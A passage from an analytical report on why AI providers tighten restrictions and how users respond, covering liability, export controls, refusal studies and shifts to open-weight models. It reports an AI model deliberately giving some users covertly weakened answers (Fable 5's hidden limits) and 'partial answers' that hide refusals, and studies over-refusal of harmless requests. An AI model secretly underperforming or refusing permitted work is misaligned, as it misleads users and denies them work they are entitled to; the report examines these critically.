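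In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz also found that after NetzDG, posts were less hateful, there were fewer hate crimes against refugees, and people used the platforms it covered more. Two of them wrote in *Moderating Without Censuring* that moderation had achieved these results without harming public debate. Müller and Schwarz are a little more cautious in a later paper, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025). They accept that removing posts may distort online speech, and they recommend clear, narrow rules that build on existing law.

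The three laws differ in ways that may explain the results.

| Law | What a company risks | How it can protect itself | Signs of excessive restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA | Up to $150,000 for each infringed work | Remove material after a complaint | Many doubtful removals |
| FOSTA | Prison for operators, and civil damages | Avoid the subject | Closure of whole sections and sites |
| NetzDG | Fines for systematic failure | Run a complaints system that mostly works | Few, but the data are poor |

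Under NetzDG, one missed post was unlikely to cost a company much, so L was small for each decision even though the maximum fine was large. FOSTA's penalties were personal, and its boundaries were unclear. If this explanation is right, the design of an AI liability law will matter more than how large its penalties look. A duty to maintain a working procedure for responding to suicidal users should cause less overblocking than unlimited damages for every conversation that ends badly.

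### What AI companies changed after lawsuits and laws

Several AI companies tightened their limits soon after a lawsuit or a new legal duty.

| Date | Change | What had just happened | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds suicide-prevention notices and stricter settings for minors | Megan Garcia sued the same day | Minors, and anyone who mentions self-harm |
| July 2025 | Civitai, a site for sharing image models, blocks British visitors | Child-protection duties under the Online Safety Act were about to begin | Everyone in the UK |
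| September 2025 | OpenAI starts sending signs of acute distress to its reasoning models and launches parental controls | The Raines had sued in late August | Adults and teenagers |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More families had sued, and California had passed SB 243 | Minors everywhere |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins to estimate users' ages | SB 243 had just taken effect | Users who seem to be under 18 |

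OpenAI announced the rerouting and the parental controls a week after the Raines filed their suit. The timing suggests the suit may have prompted the changes, but it can't separate the suit's effect from that of other pressures in the same few weeks. Newspapers had covered Adam Raine's death in detail, and later in September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies about chatbots and children. By mid-October, families had filed six lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

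The scope of a change can be more informative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when describing the plan to estimate users' ages that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing. A 16-year-old with a school assignment on *Romeo and Juliet* might run into that rule. He also said that OpenAI would give people the teenage version when it was unsure of their age, so some adults have to prove their age. OpenAI chose a safety margin for age, much as Anthropic does for biology, and that margin includes requests that no family would sue over.

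Character.AI went well beyond what California required. SB 243 applies only in that state and lets minors use companion chatbots if the operator takes precautions, but Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors everywhere. Its stated reasons included news reports and questions from regulators. The day before it announced the change, US senators had introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors, so the company may have been preparing for a stricter law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warned that such rules could have unintended effects. For example, a teenager could lose a chatbot they found helpful, though Garcia would probably consider that a success.

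Civitai is the clearest case of a law causing a restriction. The site blocked the UK the day before the new duties began, named the Online Safety Act as the reason and stayed open elsewhere. If the cause had been a stronger model or a press campaign, the restriction would have affected users in other countries too. British visitors lost access to everything, including models for drawing landscapes. But Civitai was small enough to find compliance expensive, and a large company with lawyers and an age-checking system would be less likely to leave.

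Researchers can sometimes detect changes that companies don't announce. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that automatically runs the same test biweekly. It asks models to repeat text from Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics and records which requests they refuse. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills. At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends such pills by post.

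If the bill caused the refusals, OpenAI had restricted far more than the bill covered, since repeating an encyclopedia article is not the same as mailing pills. Dai and colleagues do not claim that it did, and offer the coincidence only as a lead for further investigation. Another of their results supports this caution. In August GPT-4.1 had started refusing much more text about Israel, which they tentatively connect to the war in Gaza rather than to any change in liability.

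### The June 2026 export controls

The most abrupt tightening of restrictions in 2026 followed a government order. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. By Friday the US government had learned of Amazon's report on getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and it placed both models under export controls, effective immediately. The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so in practice the ban applied to everyone.

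Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic judged that the exposed work was routine, but it still worked closely with the government to train the stricter classifier, knowing that it would produce more false positives for programmers. On June 26, officials allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

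In addition to the classifier, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for testing and research. A new team would watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. The company also asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, through a durable and transparent process.

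This pressure came from the government, not from liability. Nobody had sued, and Anthropic did not have to compensate anyone, but the incentive was similar. If its classifier missed this one technique, Anthropic could now lose the use of its two newest models, however little harm the miss did to the public. The company blocked behaviour that it considered almost harmless, and programmers bore part of the burden. The theory predicts this when a provider's private L rises far above the real harm. The account is Anthropic's own, and officials may have seen a danger that the company plays down.

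The pressure in this episode ended quickly, whereas a liability ruling can influence companies for decades. Officials removed the controls after 18 days, and by September Fable 5.1 was interrupting programmers much less often.

There is also little sign that the restriction spread to competitors. The order covered only Anthropic's models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The faulty Codex update of July 9 was not a reaction to the order, though it came just over a week after Fable 5 returned.

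### Other pressures, and looser limits

Improvements in models' abilities explain some restrictions better than the law does. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, which was before the export controls. It said its filters were broad because of the model's hacking and biology skills. It may also have considered lawsuits, but it put the heaviest restrictions on the subjects where the model had improved most, and the families' lawsuits concern a different subject.

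Payment companies can impose limits without a court's involvement. Balkin lists PayPal, Mastercard and Visa among the businesses that states and campaigners press to control speech. Civitai lost its card processor over sexual content in May 2025 and banned models that imitate real people the same month. The ban applied in every country, unlike the British block two months later. New laws on sexual deepfakes were also arriving, so the payment dispute may not fully explain the ban.

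App stores have similar power. In November 2018 Apple removed the blogging app Tumblr from its store after child sexual abuse material appeared on the service, and a few weeks later Tumblr banned nearly all adult content. A researcher who attributed the ban to FOSTA, which had become law eight months earlier, would probably be mistaking Apple's influence for the law's.

Companies also loosen their limits, sometimes while lawsuits against them are pending. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which matched what OpenAI had said about the model. The researchers connect such changes to politics as well as engineering. OpenAI revised its rules to favour "intellectual freedom" shortly after the US administration changed in 2025, and that July the new administration announced that federal agencies would buy only models it considered ideologically neutral.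 In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman said OpenAI would relax its limits for adults and allow erotica for those who verified their age, though the company later postponed the erotica. Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August 2026 without any change in its legal position that would explain it.

These examples show that restrictions do not always tighten, but liability could still have a narrower effect. In 2025 OpenAI became more permissive about politics, where people rarely sue chatbot companies, and stricter about self-harm and children, where they do. The threshold formula would produce this pattern if L rose in only some categories. Ordinary concern for teenagers would also produce it, because that concern was strongest about self-harm and children.

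### How to isolate the law's effect

The comparison of German and Austrian tweets suggests a better test for AI. Researchers would send the same harmless requests to the same service from places with and without a new law, before and after it took effect. Suppose the service at first blocks 2% of harmless questions about medicines in both places. A year later it blocks 5% where the law applies and 3% elsewhere. The 1-point rise elsewhere presumably has some other cause, such as a new model, so the law's effect is

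(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 percentage points

This holds only if the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The European Union's new product liability directive may allow a test of whether legal exposure makes restrictions spread. Austria is behind schedule in adopting it, so researchers could compare Austria with member states that meet the deadline. The directive's influence on Austrian judges and its exemption for products already on sale would weaken the contrast. The main limitation is that the test works only for companies that set their filters country by country. A company with one policy for all of Europe would show no difference between countries, even if the directive had changed that policy.

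For those companies, researchers have to compare products. SB 243 puts its duties on the operator of a companion app, so researchers could send the same messages to the app and, through the API, to the model behind it. If the app became stricter in January 2026 and the model did not, a change in the model could not be the reason. Some of the messages should be on related subjects, such as a short story about grief, to show whether the restriction had spread beyond what the law requires.

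Bad press about companion apps could produce the same result, so the researchers would need a comparison group of apps that got the same press but were not covered by the law, perhaps because they do not operate in California. They would also need measurements from before the law took effect. Dai and colleagues have published their prompts and code and were already collecting data in the summer of 2025, but they tested how models handle encyclopedia text, not how companion apps respond to lonely teenagers.

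## What restrictions do to user trust

A company may tighten its filters because of a lawsuit, a government order or a stronger model, but its users see only the result, such as a refusal, a weaker answer or a new demand to keep their data. Researchers have measured several reactions to such changes. Satisfaction is how a user rates an answer. Continued use is behavior such as sending another message or renewing a subscription. Trust is the expectation that the service will do what its provider says, even where the user can't check.

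A restriction can affect a user's satisfaction, continued use or trust without affecting the other two. A security consultant might be annoyed when Claude passes a request to an older model, keep using Claude because a client's report is due on Friday, and trust Anthropic as much as before because a notice announced the switch. Another user might be pleased with an answer but lose trust in the provider after learning that it had secretly weakened the answer. The studies mostly measure satisfaction and continued use, while the evidence on trust comes mainly from a few public disputes.

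### Do users carry on after a refusal?

Comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would exaggerate the effect of refusals, because models refuse risky requests more often and people who send such requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in models' responses. A model that receives the same prompt twice may answer once and refuse once, so chance partly determines which of two similar users gets a refusal.

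Suppose a model receives nearly the same question in 200 conversations and refuses it in half of them. If 60 of the 100 users who got an answer write again, but only 50 of the 100 who got a refusal do, refusing cost 10 percentage points of continued use. In Kireyev's notation, the effect is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Y is 1 if the user sends another message after the model's first reply and 0 otherwise. Y(1) is the outcome after a refusal, and Y(0) is the outcome the same conversation would have had without one. T = 1 limits the average to conversations in which the model refused. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one conversation, so conversations with near-identical prompts supply the missing outcome.

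Close matches are scarce, so Kireyev also trained statistical models to predict how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue, based on each prompt's content and its score from an automated moderation tool. The main estimate uses both predictions to correct the comparison. For example, users whom the open-weight model Koala-13b refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users, but the correction reduced that gap to about 3 points.

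Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a research site where people try out different models. Thirteen combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These are some of the results:

| Model and sample | Change in users continuing after a refusal (percentage points) | Clear effect? |
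|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version, extra risky prompts | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version, extra risky prompts | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version, extra risky prompts | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, extra risky prompts | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, extra risky prompts | +8.2 | No |

"No clear effect" can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the estimate is too imprecise to show its direction. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so refusals probably made almost no difference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 22.2, so it is unclear whether refusals drove users away or kept them writing.

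Even if GPT-3.5 Turbo's users did write more after a refusal, they were not necessarily content. Of all their follow-up messages, 41% were empty, which made the model produce a new reply. Of those that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Continued use can mean that a user is still trying to get past the refusal.

The number of users lost per refusal also depends on who the users are. The same version of GPT-4o lost more than twice as many users per refusal in general traffic as in the sample with extra risky prompts. This may be because people who often send risky prompts expect some refusals and don't give up so easily.

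Kireyev's results have several limits as evidence about today's hosted services:

- The models are old. GPT-4.1 mini dates from 2025, and the largest effect comes from a model released in March 2023.
- The refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate classifiers. A fallback gives the user an answer from another model, so it may drive fewer people away.
- The outcome is one further message in one conversation. Someone who stops writing may return the next day, and someone who continues may cancel a subscription a month later.
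- The users came from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.
- Something the method didn't measure may have influenced both the refusal and the user's decision. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but the other seven are easier to overturn.

The method would also be hard to apply to an input classifier, which normally gives the same request the same score every time, so chance has little effect on the outcome. Kireyev had a similar problem with a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which refused 68% of risky prompts, often so predictably that it left too few comparable conversations in which it had answered.

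Even the largest estimate implies a small overall loss if refusals are rare. If a service refused 1% of conversations and each refusal raised the chance of abandonment by 17 percentage points, users would abandon about 0.17% of all conversations because of refusals. As with wrong blocks, people in a particular profession could still get refusals every day even if the average is low. A company can check its own logs by labelling the refusals, which costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

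### What people think of refusals

People prefer an answer to a refusal. Kireyev describes a 2025 study by Stefan Pasch, which used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary replies won 36%. Pasch didn't adjust for differences between the prompts, so those differences may explain some of the gap.

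*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better-worded refusal would help. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies. For each request, they imagined having an assigned motive. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might imagine being a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people.

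The chatbot answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, declined but offered related information, or gave a partial answer too general to act on. Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a harmful motive, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to what a provider should allow. Flat refusals did worst, lowering ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again more than twice as much as partial answers did.

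Zheng and colleagues define partial answers as deliberately vague or incomplete replies that appear cooperative, with no indication that anything is missing. Participants in the experiment preferred them to the nearest open equivalent, a reply that declined and then offered related information. Some of the partial answer's appeal may therefore come from hiding the refusal.

Participants also rated each reply immediately after reading it. They never relied on a vague answer and later discovered what it left out, so the experiment can't show how that discovery affects trust.

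*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated refusals. Each of the 599 participants saw 18 questions with prepared replies. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, either with or without an explanation. Participants judged the accuracy of the answers it gave, half of which were false.

Explanations raised average satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5 when people saw two refusals. When they saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The system gave only two reasons, that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice. This repetition may have made the explanations seem like stock phrases. A biologist who sees the same notice with every question might react the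 same way.

Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A company that trains its model only to satisfy users could therefore teach it to guess.

Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of one that never did, even though occasionally admitting ignorance might make an adviser seem more credible. Their overall opinion of the system didn't differ clearly between the groups either. That opinion is only partly a measure of trust, because it combined 13 ratings that covered qualities such as friendliness and usefulness as well as whether the system seemed trustworthy, believable and reliable.

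Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did, a difference that did not show in the averages. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a model that guesses puts them at more risk.

These refusals were due to missing knowledge. Users may react quite differently to "I don't know" than to a refusal that implies they are dangerous, so the findings may not apply to safety filters. The high rate of false answers may also have lowered everyone's opinion of the system so far that a few refusals made little difference.

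### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it gave some users deliberately weakened answers without telling them. The limits applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original explanation from Anthropic's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. Anthropic could weaken answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or fine-tuning a small number of its parameters.

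According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous AI without adequate safeguards, though it remained unsure how severe the risk was. It hid the limits so that users could not probe them for weaknesses.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the system card, but the card was 319 pages long and couldn't tell a user which answers were affected. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and that every restricted answer is poor too. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic, the hidden limits would account for about 0.6% of all poor answers:

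0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05 × 99.97) ≈ 0.6%

An average user who blamed the restriction for a poor answer would almost always be wrong. But the affected requests came mostly from a few organisations. If the limits applied to 30% of an AI laboratory's requests and made all of those answers poor, and 5% of its other answers were poor anyway, the limits would account for about 90% of its poor answers (30 / (30 + 0.05 × 70)). Neither the average user nor the laboratory could tell from an answer whether it had been limited, so a hidden limit on very few requests gave every user a reason to doubt a poor answer.

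The objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that they came from both advocates of open models and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert complained that his access had been "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that concentrating these abilities would slow science.

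The objections from Anthropic's usual allies suggest that secrecy can make even a company's supporters trust it less. Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Adding a notice to each restricted answer would not address his objection.

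Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those flagged for biology and cybersecurity already did, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The next day it rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and listed the changes at the front.

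Making the limits visible risked more false positives. In the revised card, Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. But the total harm also depends on how much damage each mistake does. A user who sees a fallback knows that another model wrote the answer and can report an error or try again elsewhere, whereas a user whose answer is secretly weakened might build on it. If a hidden mistake does ten times as much damage as a visible one, a visible filter does more harm than a hidden one only if it makes more than ten times as many mistakes.

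Hidden false positives are also hard for outsiders to count. Users who don't know that the filter acted can't report it, so they had to take Anthropic's word that there were very few.

The episode shows what angered prominent researchers, but not how many customers lost trust or whether the apology restored it. Subscription figures would not show this either, because the government's export order took Fable 5 offline on June 12, and any customers who left that month may have been reacting to the shutdown instead.

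### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-4o users

Users were already wary of automatic switching. Nine months earlier, in August 2025, OpenAI had angered them with a less secretive substitution when it launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between models for them. Fortune (2025) described the response as a "trust crisis". Some users had lost models they treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, developers complained of worse performance, and many blamed the router.

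In September, OpenAI began testing a second router, this one as a safety filter. In a post soon after the Raine family's lawsuit, the company had described it as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". According to The Decoder, OpenAI later said that it covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. A person who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner could receive a reply from GPT-5 or a stricter variant when the conversation turned personal.

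After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said publicly that the router evaluated each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is more disclosure than came with Fable 5's hidden limits, but it depends on the user suspecting a switch, and someone writing about a bereavement is unlikely to stop and ask which model is replying.

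Paying subscribers also objected that they couldn't turn the router off. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits their tolerance for risk. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, another subscriber reported choosing GPT-4o but repeatedly seeing GPT-5 named under the replies, and suspected that OpenAI was quietly phasing out the older model. It is unclear whether the safety router caused those switches, but the post shows how users may suspect a commercial motive when a company doesn't explain a change.

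OpenAI had a better reason to be discreet than Anthropic did. A banner announcing that software had detected emotional distress might embarrass a vulnerable person or end the conversation. OpenAI also said it was sending these messages to models designed to handle them with extra care, whereas Anthropic was deliberately making Fable 5 less useful. But a label naming the model under each reply would have disclosed the switch without mentioning the user's feelings.

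### Who keeps the logs

A safeguard can also weaken customers' trust in a company even if it blocks nothing. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and its other most capable models. Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer plans, so the change mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, many of which had promised their clients that outsiders would not keep their information.

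Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through, and a spying or extortion campaign may look harmless one message at a time. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they can't alter records each access.

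These protections did not satisfy everyone. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed a report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the model because of the new data retention rule. Meanwhile, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) was offering Fable 5 to customers with a warning that it required data retention, unlike the other Claude models GitHub offered. The ARC Prize Foundation had also kept its secret test questions away from the model because of the retention rule.

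Anthropic expected its data-retention rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The company still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI agreed that it needed to look across conversations. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. But on August 19 OpenAI previewed a system meant to find such patterns without giving its staff access to the conversations. Either the customer would store the data, or OpenAI would store it under encryption keys the customer controlled. In both cases, OpenAI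 would receive only a narrow safety signal.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design it. They generally accepted the case for monitoring, but had two practical objections to the June rule:

- Adding Anthropic as a company that holds sensitive data meant notifying their own customers, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits.
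- Only certain people may read some material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and the customers already had staff with the necessary training and clearance.

Under the new system, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software checks recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

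The design reduces how much trust a customer needs. A bank that holds the keys doesn't have to rely on a promise about who will open its files, though it still has to trust Anthropic's software to handle the data as described. The bank also takes on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the bank's security team must now deal with the alerts.

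This arrangement works well against threats that the customer also wants to stop, such as a thief using an employee's credentials or an agent damaging files. It would work less well if the customer were planning the misuse, because the people who are warned might be the ones responsible.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. That concession is hard to reconcile with the August claim that retention was essential, unless the company considered those customers unusually safe. Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic never explained why it chose 30 days. The company also did not disclose how much recent traffic the new system examines, which would help customers judge whether an attacker could escape detection by working slowly.

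According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applied to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, while businesses provided most of Anthropic's revenue. Large customers could negotiate for control of their data, but individuals who distrusted the rule could only accept it or use another model.

### Can filters raise trust?

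Some businesses say the new safeguards will let them use Claude more widely. Anthropic's announcement includes an endorsement from a firm that expects to use AI in regulated and sensitive work where it couldn't before. Wells Fargo's security chief said the system gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". These statements are weak evidence about customers in general, because Anthropic chose which ones to publish. Help Net Security describes the companies that advised on the design as a self-selected group of large buyers.

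The endorsements are also mostly about control over data. The new system doesn't change how the model behaves, so the filters still block the same requests. A bank may value the monitoring because it could reveal a stolen password, but still dislike the filter that interrupts its programmers.

Many parents think the filters block too little. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia lost confidence in chatbot companies because they believed the companies had failed to protect their sons. Better safeguards might lead parents like them to trust a service more. The experiments by Zheng, Nahar and their colleagues don't test this, because participants judged replies to their own real or pretended requests, not what a filter kept from someone else.

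The same restriction could raise one person's trust and lower another's. OpenAI's plan to give the teenage version of ChatGPT to anyone whose age it can't establish may reassure parents but insult adults who have to prove their age. Average trust in a survey of both groups might stay the same even though each group's trust had changed.

Researchers would also need to check whether any added trust was justified. The Raines had seen no need to watch over a homework helper. If a prominent safety label led other parents to supervise less, and the filter still missed conversations about suicide, the added trust would put their children at more risk.

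## Whether restricted users move to open and self-hosted models

After Claude Code stopped partway through his security fix, Herman Õunapuu switched to an open-weight model run by a European host. Hosted open-weight models, models run on one's own computer, and uncensored models are separate markets, and growth in one is not evidence of growth in another.

| Market | Who can still filter requests or cut the user off | What public data can count |
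|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model through a host | The host | Tokens and spending on some platforms |
| Self-hosted model | Nobody outside | Very little, because the model runs on private machines |
| Uncensored model, hosted or at home | The host, if there is one | Copies on sharing sites, and apps that use them |

The first market has grown enormously, mostly because of price. Filters have clearly driven some people to open-weight models, but in the best-documented cases users switched for a single task and may well have gone back to Claude or ChatGPT for everything else.

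### What OpenRouter's figures count

Most claims about a shift to open models rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025, and their share tended to jump when a strong new open model came out.

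Role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story or game, made up about 52% of the open-weight tokens, and programming came second. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, suggest that role-players like open models partly because content filters constrain those models less. They could not test this because they saw no prompts or answers. They took the subject labels from an automated Google classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of its traffic.

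Another of their results gives the explanation some support. Closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 but only about 42% by late that year. Over the same months, they kept most of the programming work. Open models are cheaper for both kinds of work, so price alone doesn't explain why role-players left closed models faster. Filters might explain it, although programmers may also need the strongest model more.

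Across all models, the classifier put nearly 60% of role-play tokens under role-playing games and only 15.4% under adult content. This also counts against the idea that restrictions push users to open models, because most of this traffic is not the kind that a filter would obviously stop. Some of it might still be blocked. Gemini users, for example, complained about blocked stories that mentioned blood.

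The figures for 2026 mostly count Chinese models instead of open-weight ones:

| Period | What the figure counts | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Open-weight models, all OpenRouter users | About 33% |
| The 12 months to early February 2026 | Chinese models, US companies only | 11% |
| Weekly from February 8, 2026 | Chinese models, US companies only | Over 30%, with a peak of 46% |
| One week in July 2026 | Chinese models, US companies only | 57% |
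| Week to November 22, 2026 | Chinese models in the top nine, all users | 53% |

The second and third rows come from CNBC, as quoted by Human Progress, and the July figure comes from Fortune (2026). The last row is calculated from figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. *Chinese LLMs Rank First* reports 111 trillion tokens for the six Chinese models in the top nine, out of 210 trillion in total. A year earlier, OpenRouter's total weekly volume was about 7 trillion tokens.

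These figures cover Chinese models, which are not necessarily open-weight, and leave out American and European open-weight models. Still, Chinese and open-weight models overlap heavily. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that OpenRouter's five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because people who use a marketplace are more likely to want to compare models and switch between them. A company that is happy with Claude can buy it from Anthropic or a cloud provider, and that traffic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Yicai Global notes that the data also omits consumer apps and models that companies run on their own premises, so it can't measure self-hosting.

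### Why price confuses the reading

According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, an OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. The gap with the most expensive models is even wider. Fortune reported that a million output tokens in July cost $50 with Claude Fable 5, $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and about 87 cents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

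Such prices inflate open models' share when it is measured in tokens. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on a closed model and $100 on an open one that costs 80% less per token. It gets five times as many tokens from the open model, which accounts for 83% of the company's tokens but half of its spending. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models grew to more than half of its usage.

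An open model can save less on a finished task than its price per token implies, because it may use more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If an open model needs 2.6 times as many tokens for the same work, a 60% per-token discount disappears and a 90% discount shrinks to about 74%.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But more expensive models tend to be better, and the comparison didn't separate price from quality. A developer choosing between two models that do the job equally well may still care a great deal about price.

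Companies that publicly explain a switch usually cite cost. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saves millions. The delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi "lower-level work" in programming. Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models are too expensive.

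Jon Gordner, a founder of the startup Comment.io, told NPR that saving a few dollars isn't worth weeks of work fixing a cheaper model's mistakes (Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026)). He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were subsidising their subscriptions, and that he would look at Chinese models if the subsidies ended.

DigitalToday reported in June that several American AI companies had replaced flat-rate subscriptions with charges per token, and that Amazon, Walmart and other large customers were capping AI use or steering staff to cheaper models. Fable 5 launched with its broad filters the same month, so an increase in open-model use that summer could be due to either the pricing changes or the filters.

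If users were leaving hosted models because of filters, they would move their work on security, biology and some kinds of fiction soon after the provider tightened its filter. A price difference would instead move routine work on every subject. OpenRouter already labels a sample of its traffic by subject, so it could check whether open-weight models gained more in the blocked subjects than in others after June 9.

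### After the June order

The government's June 12 order took Fable 5 away from everyone, a much heavier restriction than a filter. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, collected predictions that the order would help open models. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States until they knew how the US government would treat future models. But Gordon also noted that the four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese the week before the order, so it can't have caused their lead.

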